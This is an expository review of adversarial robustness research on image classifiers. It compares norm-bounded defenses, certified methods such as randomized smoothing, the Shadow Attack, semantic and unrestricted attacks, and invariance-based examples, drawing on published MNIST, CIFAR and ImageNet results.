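In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) gave better evidence of the MNIST model's weakness in other norms. They attacked it with many methods and much smaller changes than Sharma and Chen's, and compared it with an undefended network and two versions of their own defense, analysis by synthesis (ABS). ABS has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best reproduces the image. The second version, binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white.

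| Accuracy under attack | l-infinity 0.3 | l2 1.5 | 12 pixels changed (l0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Mądry and colleagues' model | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Changing a handful of pixels fooled the adversarially trained model on every image, making it less robust to such changes than a network with no defense. In l2 it was still somewhat more robust than the undefended network. Neither version of ABS did well in all three norms either.

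Schott and colleagues concluded that Mądry's model "overfits" the l-infinity norm. They also pointed out that its lead over Binary ABS depended on epsilon. Mądry's model led by 88% to 77% at 0.3, the value it was trained for, but Binary ABS would have been well ahead at 0.35. Half of the images withstood changes of up to 0.44 on Binary ABS, compared with 0.34 on Mądry's model.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) called the charge of overfitting "somewhat unfair", because the model does what its developers trained it to do. This objection is reasonable, since overfitting normally means doing well on the training data and badly on new data of the same kind, whereas this model resists l-infinity attacks on images outside its training data.

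Tramèr and Boneh also found how the network does this. Almost every MNIST pixel is either black (0) or white (1), and the network's first layer has learned some filters that give no output until a pixel rises above 0.3 and others that give none until it rises above 0.7. Raising a black pixel by 0.3 or less leaves these filters off, and lowering a white pixel by 0.3 or less leaves them on. An attacker who may change a few pixels by more than 0.3 can switch the filters, and the rest of the network has little protection against that.

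The filters also make the weakness harder to find with gradient-based attacks. While a filter is off, a slight change to the pixel has no effect on the filter, so the gradient doesn't indicate that a larger change would. At an l1 limit of 10, Tramèr and Boneh's gradient-based attack left the model with 66.9% accuracy. An attack that uses only the model's answers, adding noise until the answer is wrong and then restoring as many pixels as it can, reduced accuracy to 15.0%. Sharma and Chen had avoided the problem by taking their gradients from undefended models.

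Besides their l-infinity results, Mądry and colleagues reported that fooling the model took a median l2 change of more than 5. Schott and colleagues showed that this figure was too high by getting it down to 1.4 with an attack that doesn't need gradients. Both figures are in l2, so nobody can dismiss the lower one as using the wrong norm.

### Training against several norms

If a defense claims robustness in several norms, an attacker may use any of them. The usual score is union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack. It can't be higher than the model's lowest accuracy in any single norm, and it is often lower, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

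Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some cases no model can do well in two norms at once. They used an artificial task with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak features. Each weak feature is random, with an average slightly above zero for class +1 and equally far below zero for class −1. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 or −0.02 and a standard deviation of 1, their sum identifies the class about 98% of the time.

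An l-infinity attacker who may change each feature by 0.04 can make all the weak features look like the other class, but can hardly affect the strong one. An l1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but would need 400 to shift all the weak ones. If the l-infinity attacker alters an input from class +1, the result has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. If the l1 attacker alters an input from class −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, and their correct answers differ, so the accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. Their average is therefore no better than guessing.

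Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images need not behave like this, but their experiments also showed a trade-off. On CIFAR-10 they trained one model against l-infinity changes of 4/255, another against l1 changes of 7.84, and a third against whichever attack did more damage to each training image.

| Trained against | Accuracy, l-infinity | Accuracy, l1 | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
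| l1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The worse of the two | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against both attacks lowered accuracy by about five points in l-infinity and four in l1, compared with the specialized models. Without a trade-off, union accuracy could have reached 66.2%. The l-infinity model did best by the usual measure but was by far the worst against an attacker who could choose either attack.

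On MNIST, the best accuracy against an attacker who could choose an l1, l2 or l-infinity perturbation was only 52.4%, although models trained for a single norm reached at least 71.8% in that norm. The jointly trained models had learned the same threshold filters. These kept the l1 and l2 attacks used in training from finding adversarial examples, so the models only seemed to be learning to resist those attacks.

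A model with a good union score can still be vulnerable to attackers who combine methods. When Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between an l1 change and an l-infinity change, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. Accuracy fell considerably further when they combined l-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts, which lp limits don't describe well.

### Results in 2026

Most leading defenses still train for one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench ranking and found that their accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower under the worst of several norms than under l-infinity. l1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained in l-infinity. *Auto-ART* describes this as evidence that testing in one norm overestimates robustness. That is true if an l-infinity score is read as a measure of general robustness, but the scores are still correct for the limit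 that RobustBench states.

Models built for several norms have improved slowly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, start with one network trained against l1 attacks and another trained against l-infinity attacks. They find a curve of intermediate networks between the two and take specialists from different points along it, for l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks and for unaltered images. In three layers of the final model, a router chooses one specialist for each input. An attacker might steer an image to the wrong specialist, so Zhang and Wang exclude any specialist whose accuracy in its weakest norm is more than two points below the best available.

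On CIFAR-100, with the three limits compared earlier, their model labels 58.3% of unaltered images correctly and has a union accuracy of 18.2%, which is 2.4 points higher than the best earlier method they tested. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, its union accuracy is 39.7%. Both union accuracies come from AutoAttack and are upper bounds. A router that switches abruptly between specialists can make gradients less useful, so an attack designed for this model might lower both numbers.

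The CIFAR-100 model's accuracy is 28.4% under l1 attacks, 36.5% under l2 and 19.7% under l-infinity. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under all three, is only about 1.5 points below the l-infinity figure, so nearly all the images that withstand l-infinity attacks also withstand the other two. Tramèr and Boneh noticed something similar in 2019, finding that most images were robust either to every attack they tried or to none.

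Union scores are hard to compare across papers because each depends on several limits at once. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy to date on CIFAR-10 under two sets of limits. Both sets allow an l1 change of 12. The first also allows 2/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, while the second allows 8/255 in l-infinity and 1.5 in l2. Zhang and Wang use 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, which matches neither set.

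## Do semantic and unrestricted attacks refute a norm-bounded guarantee?

The attackers in the disputes covered so far measured their changes in an lp norm, even when they exceeded the defender's limit or chose a different norm. Other attackers ignore norms and require only that people still recognize the picture. A semantic adversarial example is an input that keeps its meaning after a change that is large in lp norm, such as rotating or recoloring a photograph. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that people label with confidence and the model gets wrong, whether or not the attacker started from an existing image.

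Defenders can object that they never promised anything about inputs outside the norm bound. This objection is easiest to assess when the promise is a mathematical proof, since no attack can refute a correct proof. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, described an attack that makes certified classifiers mislabel an image and issue a certificate with the wrong label.

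### How randomized smoothing certifies an answer

Their main target was randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee now in use for this method. The method starts with any classifier f. To label an image x, it makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs f on each copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often.

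Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer stays the same for every change whose l2 size is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, which gives a simpler and slightly more cautious radius, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the same label, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

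The proof works by finding the worst possible f. Changing x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that give the top class with probability p_A on the original cloud, the one that suffers most from the move divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the top class's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a change of 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where g's answer could flip. Any other f that starts at 90% keeps at least as large a share after the same change.

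Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample, and the guarantee holds with a very high probability that the user sets in advance. If the predictions for the noisy copies vary too much, the classifier abstains. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of test images against l2 changes below 0.5 and for 12% against changes below 3.

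They also proved that for any change larger than R, there is some f with the same p_A and p_B for which the answer changes. So without knowing more about f, the certified region is exactly the l2 ball of radius R.

### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi and colleagues called their method the Shadow Attack. It searches for the perturbation δ that maximizes

L(x + δ) − λ_c · C(δ) − λ_tv · TV(δ) − λ_s · D(δ)

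L is the model's loss, and the other terms are penalties weighted by the λs. C measures the average change in each color channel, so it discourages tinting or brightening the whole picture. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels of δ, so it discourages roughness. D measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ from one another, so it discourages shifts in color. The attack doesn't limit any lp norm of δ. The penalties are lowest for smooth patches of lightening and darkening, which can be very large in l2 without looking like noise.

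For the attacker to obtain a certificate, the classifier must assign most of the noisy copies to the same wrong class. The attack therefore picks a wrong class, averages the loss over 400 noisy copies, and adjusts δ for 300 steps to push all of them toward that class. It repeats this for other wrong classes and keeps the best result.

One version of the attack applies a single gray pattern to all three color channels, which makes D zero. It succeeded on 98.5% of the validation images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A less restricted version, which changes each channel separately, succeeded on all of them. In one example, the classifier labels a black swan as a hook with a large certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues show pictures of their results but report no test of how people label the images.

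They then compared the average certified radius of the attack images with that of natural images.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

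On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers came with larger certificates at every noise level. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.47 means that about 83% of the noisy copies agree, and a radius of 0.65 means that about 90% do. On ImageNet, the average radii for natural and adversarial images are almost equal at the lowest noise level, and natural images have much larger radii on average at the other two. Ghiasi and colleagues write that their adversarial images received larger radii on average across models and noise levels, but this is not true at two of the three ImageNet noise levels. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet to save computing time, so a full search would probably narrow the gap.

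The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP, which certifies robustness in l-infinity. CROWN-IBP calculates the range of values that each layer of a network can produce when every input value may move by up to ε, and issues a certificate if no combination of values in those ranges can change the final answer. Eight large CIFAR-10 models trained this way for ε = 8/255 gave a correct, certified answer on an average of 28.8% of natural test images, and a wrong, certified answer on 32.7% of the attack images.

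### Why the certificates survive

Imagine two balls in the space of all images. The first has the original photograph of the swan at its center, and the smoothed classifier answers "black swan" everywhere inside it. The second has the altered photograph at its center, and the answer is "hook" everywhere inside it. The balls can't overlap, because an image in both would need two different answers. If x is the original, x′ the altered image and R the certified radius of each, their centers must be at least this far apart:

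‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ R(x) + R(x′)

If a CIFAR-10 image has a certified radius of 0.47 and its misclassified altered copy has one of 0.65, the attacker has changed the image by at least 1.12 in l2, more than twice the radius certified for the original. The larger the radius certified for the wrong label, the further the altered image must be from the original's certified ball.

Both certificates are true, because neither guarantees that the prediction is correct. Ghiasi and colleagues concede that the attack "does not invalidate the certificates produced by certifiable systems". It also doesn't lower certified accuracy, which researchers compute from the original test images. Despite the paper's title, the attack did not break Cohen and colleagues' claim.

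The attack did refute a stronger reading of the certificate, in which users may treat a large radius as a sign that the label is correct. A deployed system usually has no original image to compare with, so it computes the ball around whatever image arrives. The certificate then proves only that nobody made this image by slightly altering one that the model labels differently. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, accepting only images with a radius above 0.5 would reject many natural images and probably accept most of the attack images.

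### Rotations, shifts and changes of color

Earlier attacks from outside the ball were much simpler. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height, or three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. These small movements cause large changes in lp norm. When a white stroke on a black background moves by one pixel, some pixels along its edge change from black to white, which is an l-infinity change of 1.

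Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted each image, trying all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. They counted an image as an error if the model misclassified any of these versions.

| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained against l-infinity attacks | 98.7% | 1.2% |
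| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity attacks | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 31.4% |

Training against l-infinity attacks barely helped on CIFAR-10 and made the MNIST model much worse. Aleksander Mądry, whose group had developed that training method, was one of the researchers who reported this. The researchers took the result as a reason to study broader kinds of image similarity, and did not suggest that it refuted the group's earlier claims about l-infinity changes.

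Gradient-guided search, the usual method of attack, also did badly here. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 200 steps of it left accuracy at 62.7%, while picking the worst of ten random rotations and shifts reduced accuracy to 20.1%. The gradient search gets stuck because the loss has many small peaks as the angle and position vary. A defender who tested only with gradients would have overestimated the model's robustness to rotation.

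Defenders can search the possible attacks almost as well as attackers can, because there are only three numbers to vary. Engstrom and colleagues trained models on the worst of ten random versions of each image, then had them classify several randomly moved copies of each test image and take a vote. Worst-case accuracy rose to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. These figures are new claims with their own threat model, and someone could refute them by finding a rotation of less than 30 degrees that the grid of 775 combinations missed.

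In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Shifman and Weiss found that moving an image by one pixel still significantly changed how leading models represented about 40% of test images. They proposed a way of choosing which part of the image to classify that provably limits the effect of such shifts. With this method, a one-pixel shift could fool models on under 5% of images, and accuracy fell by about 1%.

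In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) changed colors instead. They shifted the hue of all pixels in an image by one random amount and the saturation (how colorful each pixel is) by another, leaving brightness unchanged. They tried up to 1,000 shifts per image, starting with small changes in saturation. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and from 87.3% to 8.4% for the adversarially trained model from Mądry's group.

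Hosseini and Poovendran argued that people name objects by shape more than by color, and that the objects in their recolored images remain recognizable. Their argument is plausible for ships and trucks, but it would fail for a system that sorts ripe fruit from unripe. Training on recolored images raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1%, but they warned that a network trained this way would probably remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

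### Images with no original

An attacker doesn't need an original image. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a generator that turns a list of random numbers and a chosen label into a new picture. They then searched for random numbers that produced a picture the target classifier got wrong, while a second classifier, trained along with the generator, still gave it the chosen label.

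Song and colleagues had no original image whose label they could reuse, so they showed each new image to five paid workers and used the majority's answer as the label. The workers could also reject an image as not belonging to any class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

They tested two classifiers with certificates for l-infinity changes of up to 0.1. On the stronger one, the attack succeeded 88.8% of the time, although the certificates proved that permitted changes could cause errors on at most 5.8% of images. On the other, it succeeded 86.6% of the time, against a certified maximum error of 35%.

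The 5.8% and 88.8% figures measure different things. The 5.8% is a bound on the share of dataset images that a small change can make the classifier mislabel. For the 88.8%, Song and colleagues collected only generated images that the classifier had already mislabeled, then measured the share that people accepted as the intended digit. That figure mostly reflects how well the generator produces recognizable digits. Song and colleagues say that their result "does not mean the original defense is broken", because they assumed a different threat model.

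It is reasonable to assume that an attacker can create new inputs as well as alter existing ones. Someone who wants to mislead a self-driving car could make a new stop sign, in a slightly different font or size, instead of putting stickers on an existing one. A guarantee about small changes to existing photographs would not apply to that attack.

### A contest with no distance limit

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image, including new photographs, computer renderings and edited images. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers get its code and parameters. To keep models from always abstaining, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs.

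A single confident mistake breaks a defense, because the claim under test is that the model never makes one. Half the prize money was reserved for the first defense to survive 90 days.

Since there is no distance to measure, the rules depend entirely on the label. At least three people examine each submitted image, and the organizers reject it unless all of them are certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it must be real or look photographically real, which rules out toys and drawings. Defenders can still appeal to a review board if they think an accepted image is ambiguous. Brown and Olsson (2018) explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that they discarded unclear images to make the task as easy as possible for defenders.

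The organizers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, one of them Engstrom and colleagues' search over rotations and shifts. Brown and colleagues expected some uninteresting winners, and showed that a few lines of code could stop the other two attacks by adding noise to the image and rounding the model's output. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the winning model, which scored 100% against everything in the warm-up under rules that let it abstain on a fifth of the images. The organizers wrote on the project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, that they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The notice was still there in November 2025, and the contest appears never to have opened. Nobody tested the model in the contest against attackers who could choose their own images.

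A 2021 contest on ImageNet, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021), set no distance limit on attacks. Contestants had no access to the defended models. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) describes the winning entry among 1,559 teams. It reports that human referees gave an image no points if its meaning had changed and otherwise graded its quality. The scoring therefore rewarded staying close to the original, and the winners kept their changes as small as they could.

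### Diffusion models and unforeseen attacks

Most recent unrestricted attacks use diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes an attack that uses the target classifier's gradient after each step to nudge the unfinished picture toward a wrong label. *IDATA* (2026) applies diffusion to transfer attacks.

Researchers often describe such images as natural-looking, but few have tested this carefully. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) showed altered and real ImageNet photographs to 346 people, who rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The altered images came from three color attacks, including Hosseini and Poovendran's, and three diffusion attacks, all run against a network trained to resist l-infinity changes of 4/255.

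| Attack | Type | Fooled the model | Rating, altered | Rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran's | color | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | color | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | color | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues had defined a difference of up to 0.2 points as imperceptible. The smallest difference was 1.1 points, for AdvPP, which also fooled the model least often. The most successful attack, Natural Color Fool, was the easiest to notice.

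Whether this disqualifies the attacks depends on the definition. Fazlija and colleagues count an image as an unrestricted adversarial example only if people would give it the same label as the original and would not notice the modification. Under the rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest, an obviously recolored bird is still a bird, and a model that confidently calls it a bicycle has failed. The participants judged only whether the pictures looked modified, so their ratings can't show how many of the pictures would count under the contest's rules. ACA's results are the most doubtful because ACA produces new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

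The success rates are also relevant to defenses against unforeseen attacks, meaning kinds the defender did not train for. The same l-infinity-trained network withstood 92% of the AdvPP attempts but only 8% of the Natural Color Fool attempts. Someone who knew only that the network resists small pixel changes could not have predicted which of the six attacks would succeed most often. Fazlija and colleagues did not run the attacks directly on a counterpart without l-infinity training, so it is unclear how much that training helped.

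Protection against one semantic change may not carry over to another either. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) redesigns networks to give the same answer when an object moves across the picture. The redesign achieved this but did not significantly improve robustness to rotation or scaling, and one redesigned version handled rotation worse than the original network.

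Certificates have the same limitation, although they don't have to use an lp ball. In their survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Silva and Najafirad define a certified defense for any specified set of changes, including geometric and semantic ones. A defender could in principle certify a model for all rotations up to 30 degrees. But defenders have to specify the set before they can prove anything about it, so they can't deliberately include attacks they haven't foreseen.

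Letting a model abstain, as the bird-or-bicycle contest did, avoids the need for a list of attacks, provided there is a reliable measure of when the model is likely to be wrong. The Shadow Attack shows how hard such a measure is to find. It was tested against a seemingly reasonable one, the agreement among a model's predictions on noisy copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced more agreement on wrong answers than natural images produced on any answer.

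### From distance to ambiguity

Attackers who abandon the distance limit can no longer assume that an image keeps its original label, so they have to establish the label another way, usually by asking people. The dispute is then about whether the image clearly shows what the attacker says it shows, rather than how much the image was altered.

In Song and colleagues' study, the workers accepted 88.8% of the images made to fool the stronger certified classifier across all ten digits, but only 57.3% of those meant to show a "1". Of the "1"s made to fool the other classifier, they accepted 48.3%. So by the paper's own standard, the classifiers were not wrong to give an answer other than "1" for about half of these images.

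The voting rule strongly affects whether borderline images are accepted. Suppose each person independently has a 60% chance of giving the label the attacker intended. A majority of five people will accept the image about 68% of the time, but three people will all accept it only about 22% of the time. For a clearer image, with a 90% chance per person, the figures are 99% and 73%. Song and colleagues used the majority rule. Brown and colleagues required unanimity and certainty from each person, so they would have rejected many images Song and colleagues counted as successes.

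A strict rule makes a successful attack hard to dispute, since a defender can hardly argue that an image was ambiguous when everyone was certain it showed a bicycle. But it also makes a defense's survival weaker evidence that the defense works. A model could win the bird-or-bicycle contest and still fail on every bicycle partly hidden behind a parked car, because the rules exclude such pictures. A looser rule would test more of the situations that matter in practice, though it would lead to more arguments about individual images.

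Checking labels is also slower and more expensive than checking distances. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a controlled study of one attack costs about £215. People recruited elsewhere or given different instructions might also answer differently. They tried GPT-4o, a language model, as a cheaper judge of whether images looked modified, at under five dollars per attack. It rated real photographs positively and most attacks' images negatively, but it flagged only 29% of the images from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to notice.

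## What if a permitted change alters the correct answer?

Suppose an attacker stays within the limit but changes a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5. The standard formula for robust error uses the original label, so it counts "5" as an error and "3" as correct. If the model answered "5", its developers can object that the attack was invalid because the image had become a 5. If the model still answered "3", the attacker can object that this is a mistake that robust accuracy doesn't count.

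### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) analyzed both situations in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* using a labeling oracle, O. The oracle is an imaginary judge who gives the true label of any image, or the symbol ⊥ if the image shows nothing recognizable. In experiments, people stand in for the oracle.

Take an image x that the model f classifies correctly, and an altered image x* within distance ε of it. There are two ways the model can fail:

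Sensitivity-based: f(x*) ≠ f(x)

Invariance-based: f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥

A sensitivity-based example is the ordinary kind of adversarial example. In an invariance-based example, the correct label changes and the model's answer doesn't. Which failures are possible around an image depends on the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation, where y is the image's original label:

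ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

If ε is smaller than ε*(x), no permitted change can change the image's correct label. If ε is larger, the ball contains at least one image with a different correct label, and a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball gets that image wrong.

Choosing a very small ε avoids this problem but leaves out many harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an l2 change of 19. They also added random noise of the same l2 size to the original, and the noise is practically invisible. A good model should change its label for the pineapple but not for the noise, so no single l2 limit is right for this photograph.

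The same five researchers had made the argument a year earlier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), using the extreme case of a classifier that gives every image the same answer. Such a classifier has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, but an attacker can change an image's true label however they like without changing the classifier's answer.

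They also showed that a classifier can fail in both ways because it ignores part of its input. The classifier had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions was on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. It measured the point's distance from the center but ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it was still almost 100% accurate on test data. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier will still answer "inner". An attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere, shifting more of its distance from the center into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier wrongly answers "inner". Testing only for sensitivity would find no failures among points on the inner sphere.

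### Why a better distance is hard to find

Tramèr and colleagues considered whether a better measure of distance could solve the problem. They say a distance is aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. They proved that building such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

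Someone with an aligned distance for CIFAR-10 could classify every image correctly using just one labeled picture from each of the ten classes. They could measure how far a new image is from each of the ten pictures and answer with the label of the nearest. This works because, if the new image shows a cat, the example cat must be closer than the other nine pictures. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define the distance between two images as 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't, and this distance is aligned.

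The proof is correct, but alignment is a very demanding condition. It requires a white cat on a sofa to be closer to a black cat in a tree than to a white dog on the same sofa. A threat model needs only a set of changes that preserve the label, and a small enough lp ball may provide one. The lemma therefore doesn't show that the usual limits are too large. Finding out whether they are requires showing people the altered images.

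### The MNIST study

Tramèr and colleagues looked for permitted changes that alter the correct answer for handwritten digits, where defended models had withstood unusually large changes. Their automated attack compares a test digit with training images of other digits, after rotating, shifting, slanting and resizing them to fit as closely as possible. It then moves each pixel of the test digit toward the best match by up to the permitted limit, ε. If the limit is instead on the number of pixels changed, it copies only the clusters of pixels needed to make the new digit. The attack doesn't use the model under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

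Forty people each labeled 100 images of digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered image gave it the same new label.

| Alteration | Images that people relabeled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automated, median of 25 pixels changed | 55% |
| Automated, l-infinity 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, l-infinity 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, l-infinity 0.4 | 37% |
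| By hand, l-infinity 0.4 | 88% |

At 0.4, a person with an image editor did far better than the automated attack, so the automated figures are probably well below the share of digits an attacker could change.

The results also put a ceiling on how high a good model's robust accuracy should be. Under the standard formula, a classifier that always agreed with people would be marked wrong on every image that has a label-changing perturbation within the limit. Going by the hand-made examples, it would score at most about 12% at 0.4 and 74% at 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier still scored 88% at 0.3 after four years of attacks. It can score above the ceiling only by giving the original answer to some digits that people read differently after the change.

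The next table compares four models at 0.3. The first column of figures shows robust accuracy against the original labels under standard attacks. The second shows how often each model agreed with people on the automated examples that people had relabeled.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% |
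| Mądry and colleagues' model | 92% | 0% |

The last column comes from only about 21 images, so the difference between 14% and 33% could be chance. But the two models with high robust accuracy never gave the answer that people gave.

The study's results for a certified model are harder to dismiss. The model was trained with CROWN-IBP, which tracks the range of values in each layer, and had a certified accuracy of 87% on the test set for changes of up to 0.4. On the automated examples at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would have agreed with people about as often, because people kept the original label on roughly those shares of the images. The 12% result comes from only 50 images,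 so its sampling error range is about 6% to 24%.

Tramèr and colleagues call this a break, though they accept that the proof is mathematically correct. Unlike the Shadow Attack, this attack used images inside the certified ball, so the defense's developers can't object that it exceeded the limit. They can still say that the 87% figure is true for the original labels. But if people read a certified 3 as a 5 after a permitted change, the certificate proves that the model will misclassify the altered image. The attack refuted the claim that matters to users, that the model's answers remain correct under any change of up to 0.4.

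### How a model becomes too robust

A model can ignore visible changes to a digit and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this is possible because the MNIST dataset is too tidy. Its digits are centered, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the gray, half-altered digits in the study never appear in the training or test data. A model can therefore rely on features that separate the tidy digits by a wide margin but have little to do with what makes a digit a 3 or a 5. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, which is presumably not true of handwriting in general.

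In one made-up task, an input's first feature is either −0.5 or 0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second feature is either −1 or 1, and its sign matches the label 99% of the time in the cleaned-up dataset but only slightly more than half the time elsewhere. A model that uses only the second feature has about 99% robust accuracy on the cleaned-up dataset for l-infinity changes of up to 0.99, because no such change can reverse that feature's sign. But changing the first feature by just over 0.5, which is within that limit, can reverse the true label while the model's answer stays the same.

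Rounding pixels has a similar effect. With a limit of 0.4, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.4 or lower a white one to 0.6. A classifier that first rounds every pixel at 0.5 restores both to their original values, so no permitted change to a black-and-white digit can affect its answer, even though people can still see the gray strokes. Binary ABS, which rounds pixels this way, kept 60% robust accuracy at 0.4 by the standard measure. But on images that people had relabeled after changes within that limit, its answer matched the new label only 8% of the time.

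Training for a larger ε made the problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained models with ε from 0 to 0.4, and the models agreed with people less often as ε rose. Randomly rotating and shifting the digits during training helped, but models trained this way for large ε still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method at that time improved robustness to invariance-based examples while preserving robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

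### Do labels change at 8/255?

The MNIST limit of 0.3 is about 76 steps out of 255, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, took the common view that the correct labels for CIFAR-10 images stay the same at 8/255, start to change at 16/255 and often change at 32/255. For a limit of 16/255, they trained a model to keep its answer when an altered image still looks like the original, and to move partway toward a new class when it doesn't. Since they couldn't ask people about every training image, they used the model's own predictions in place of human labels.

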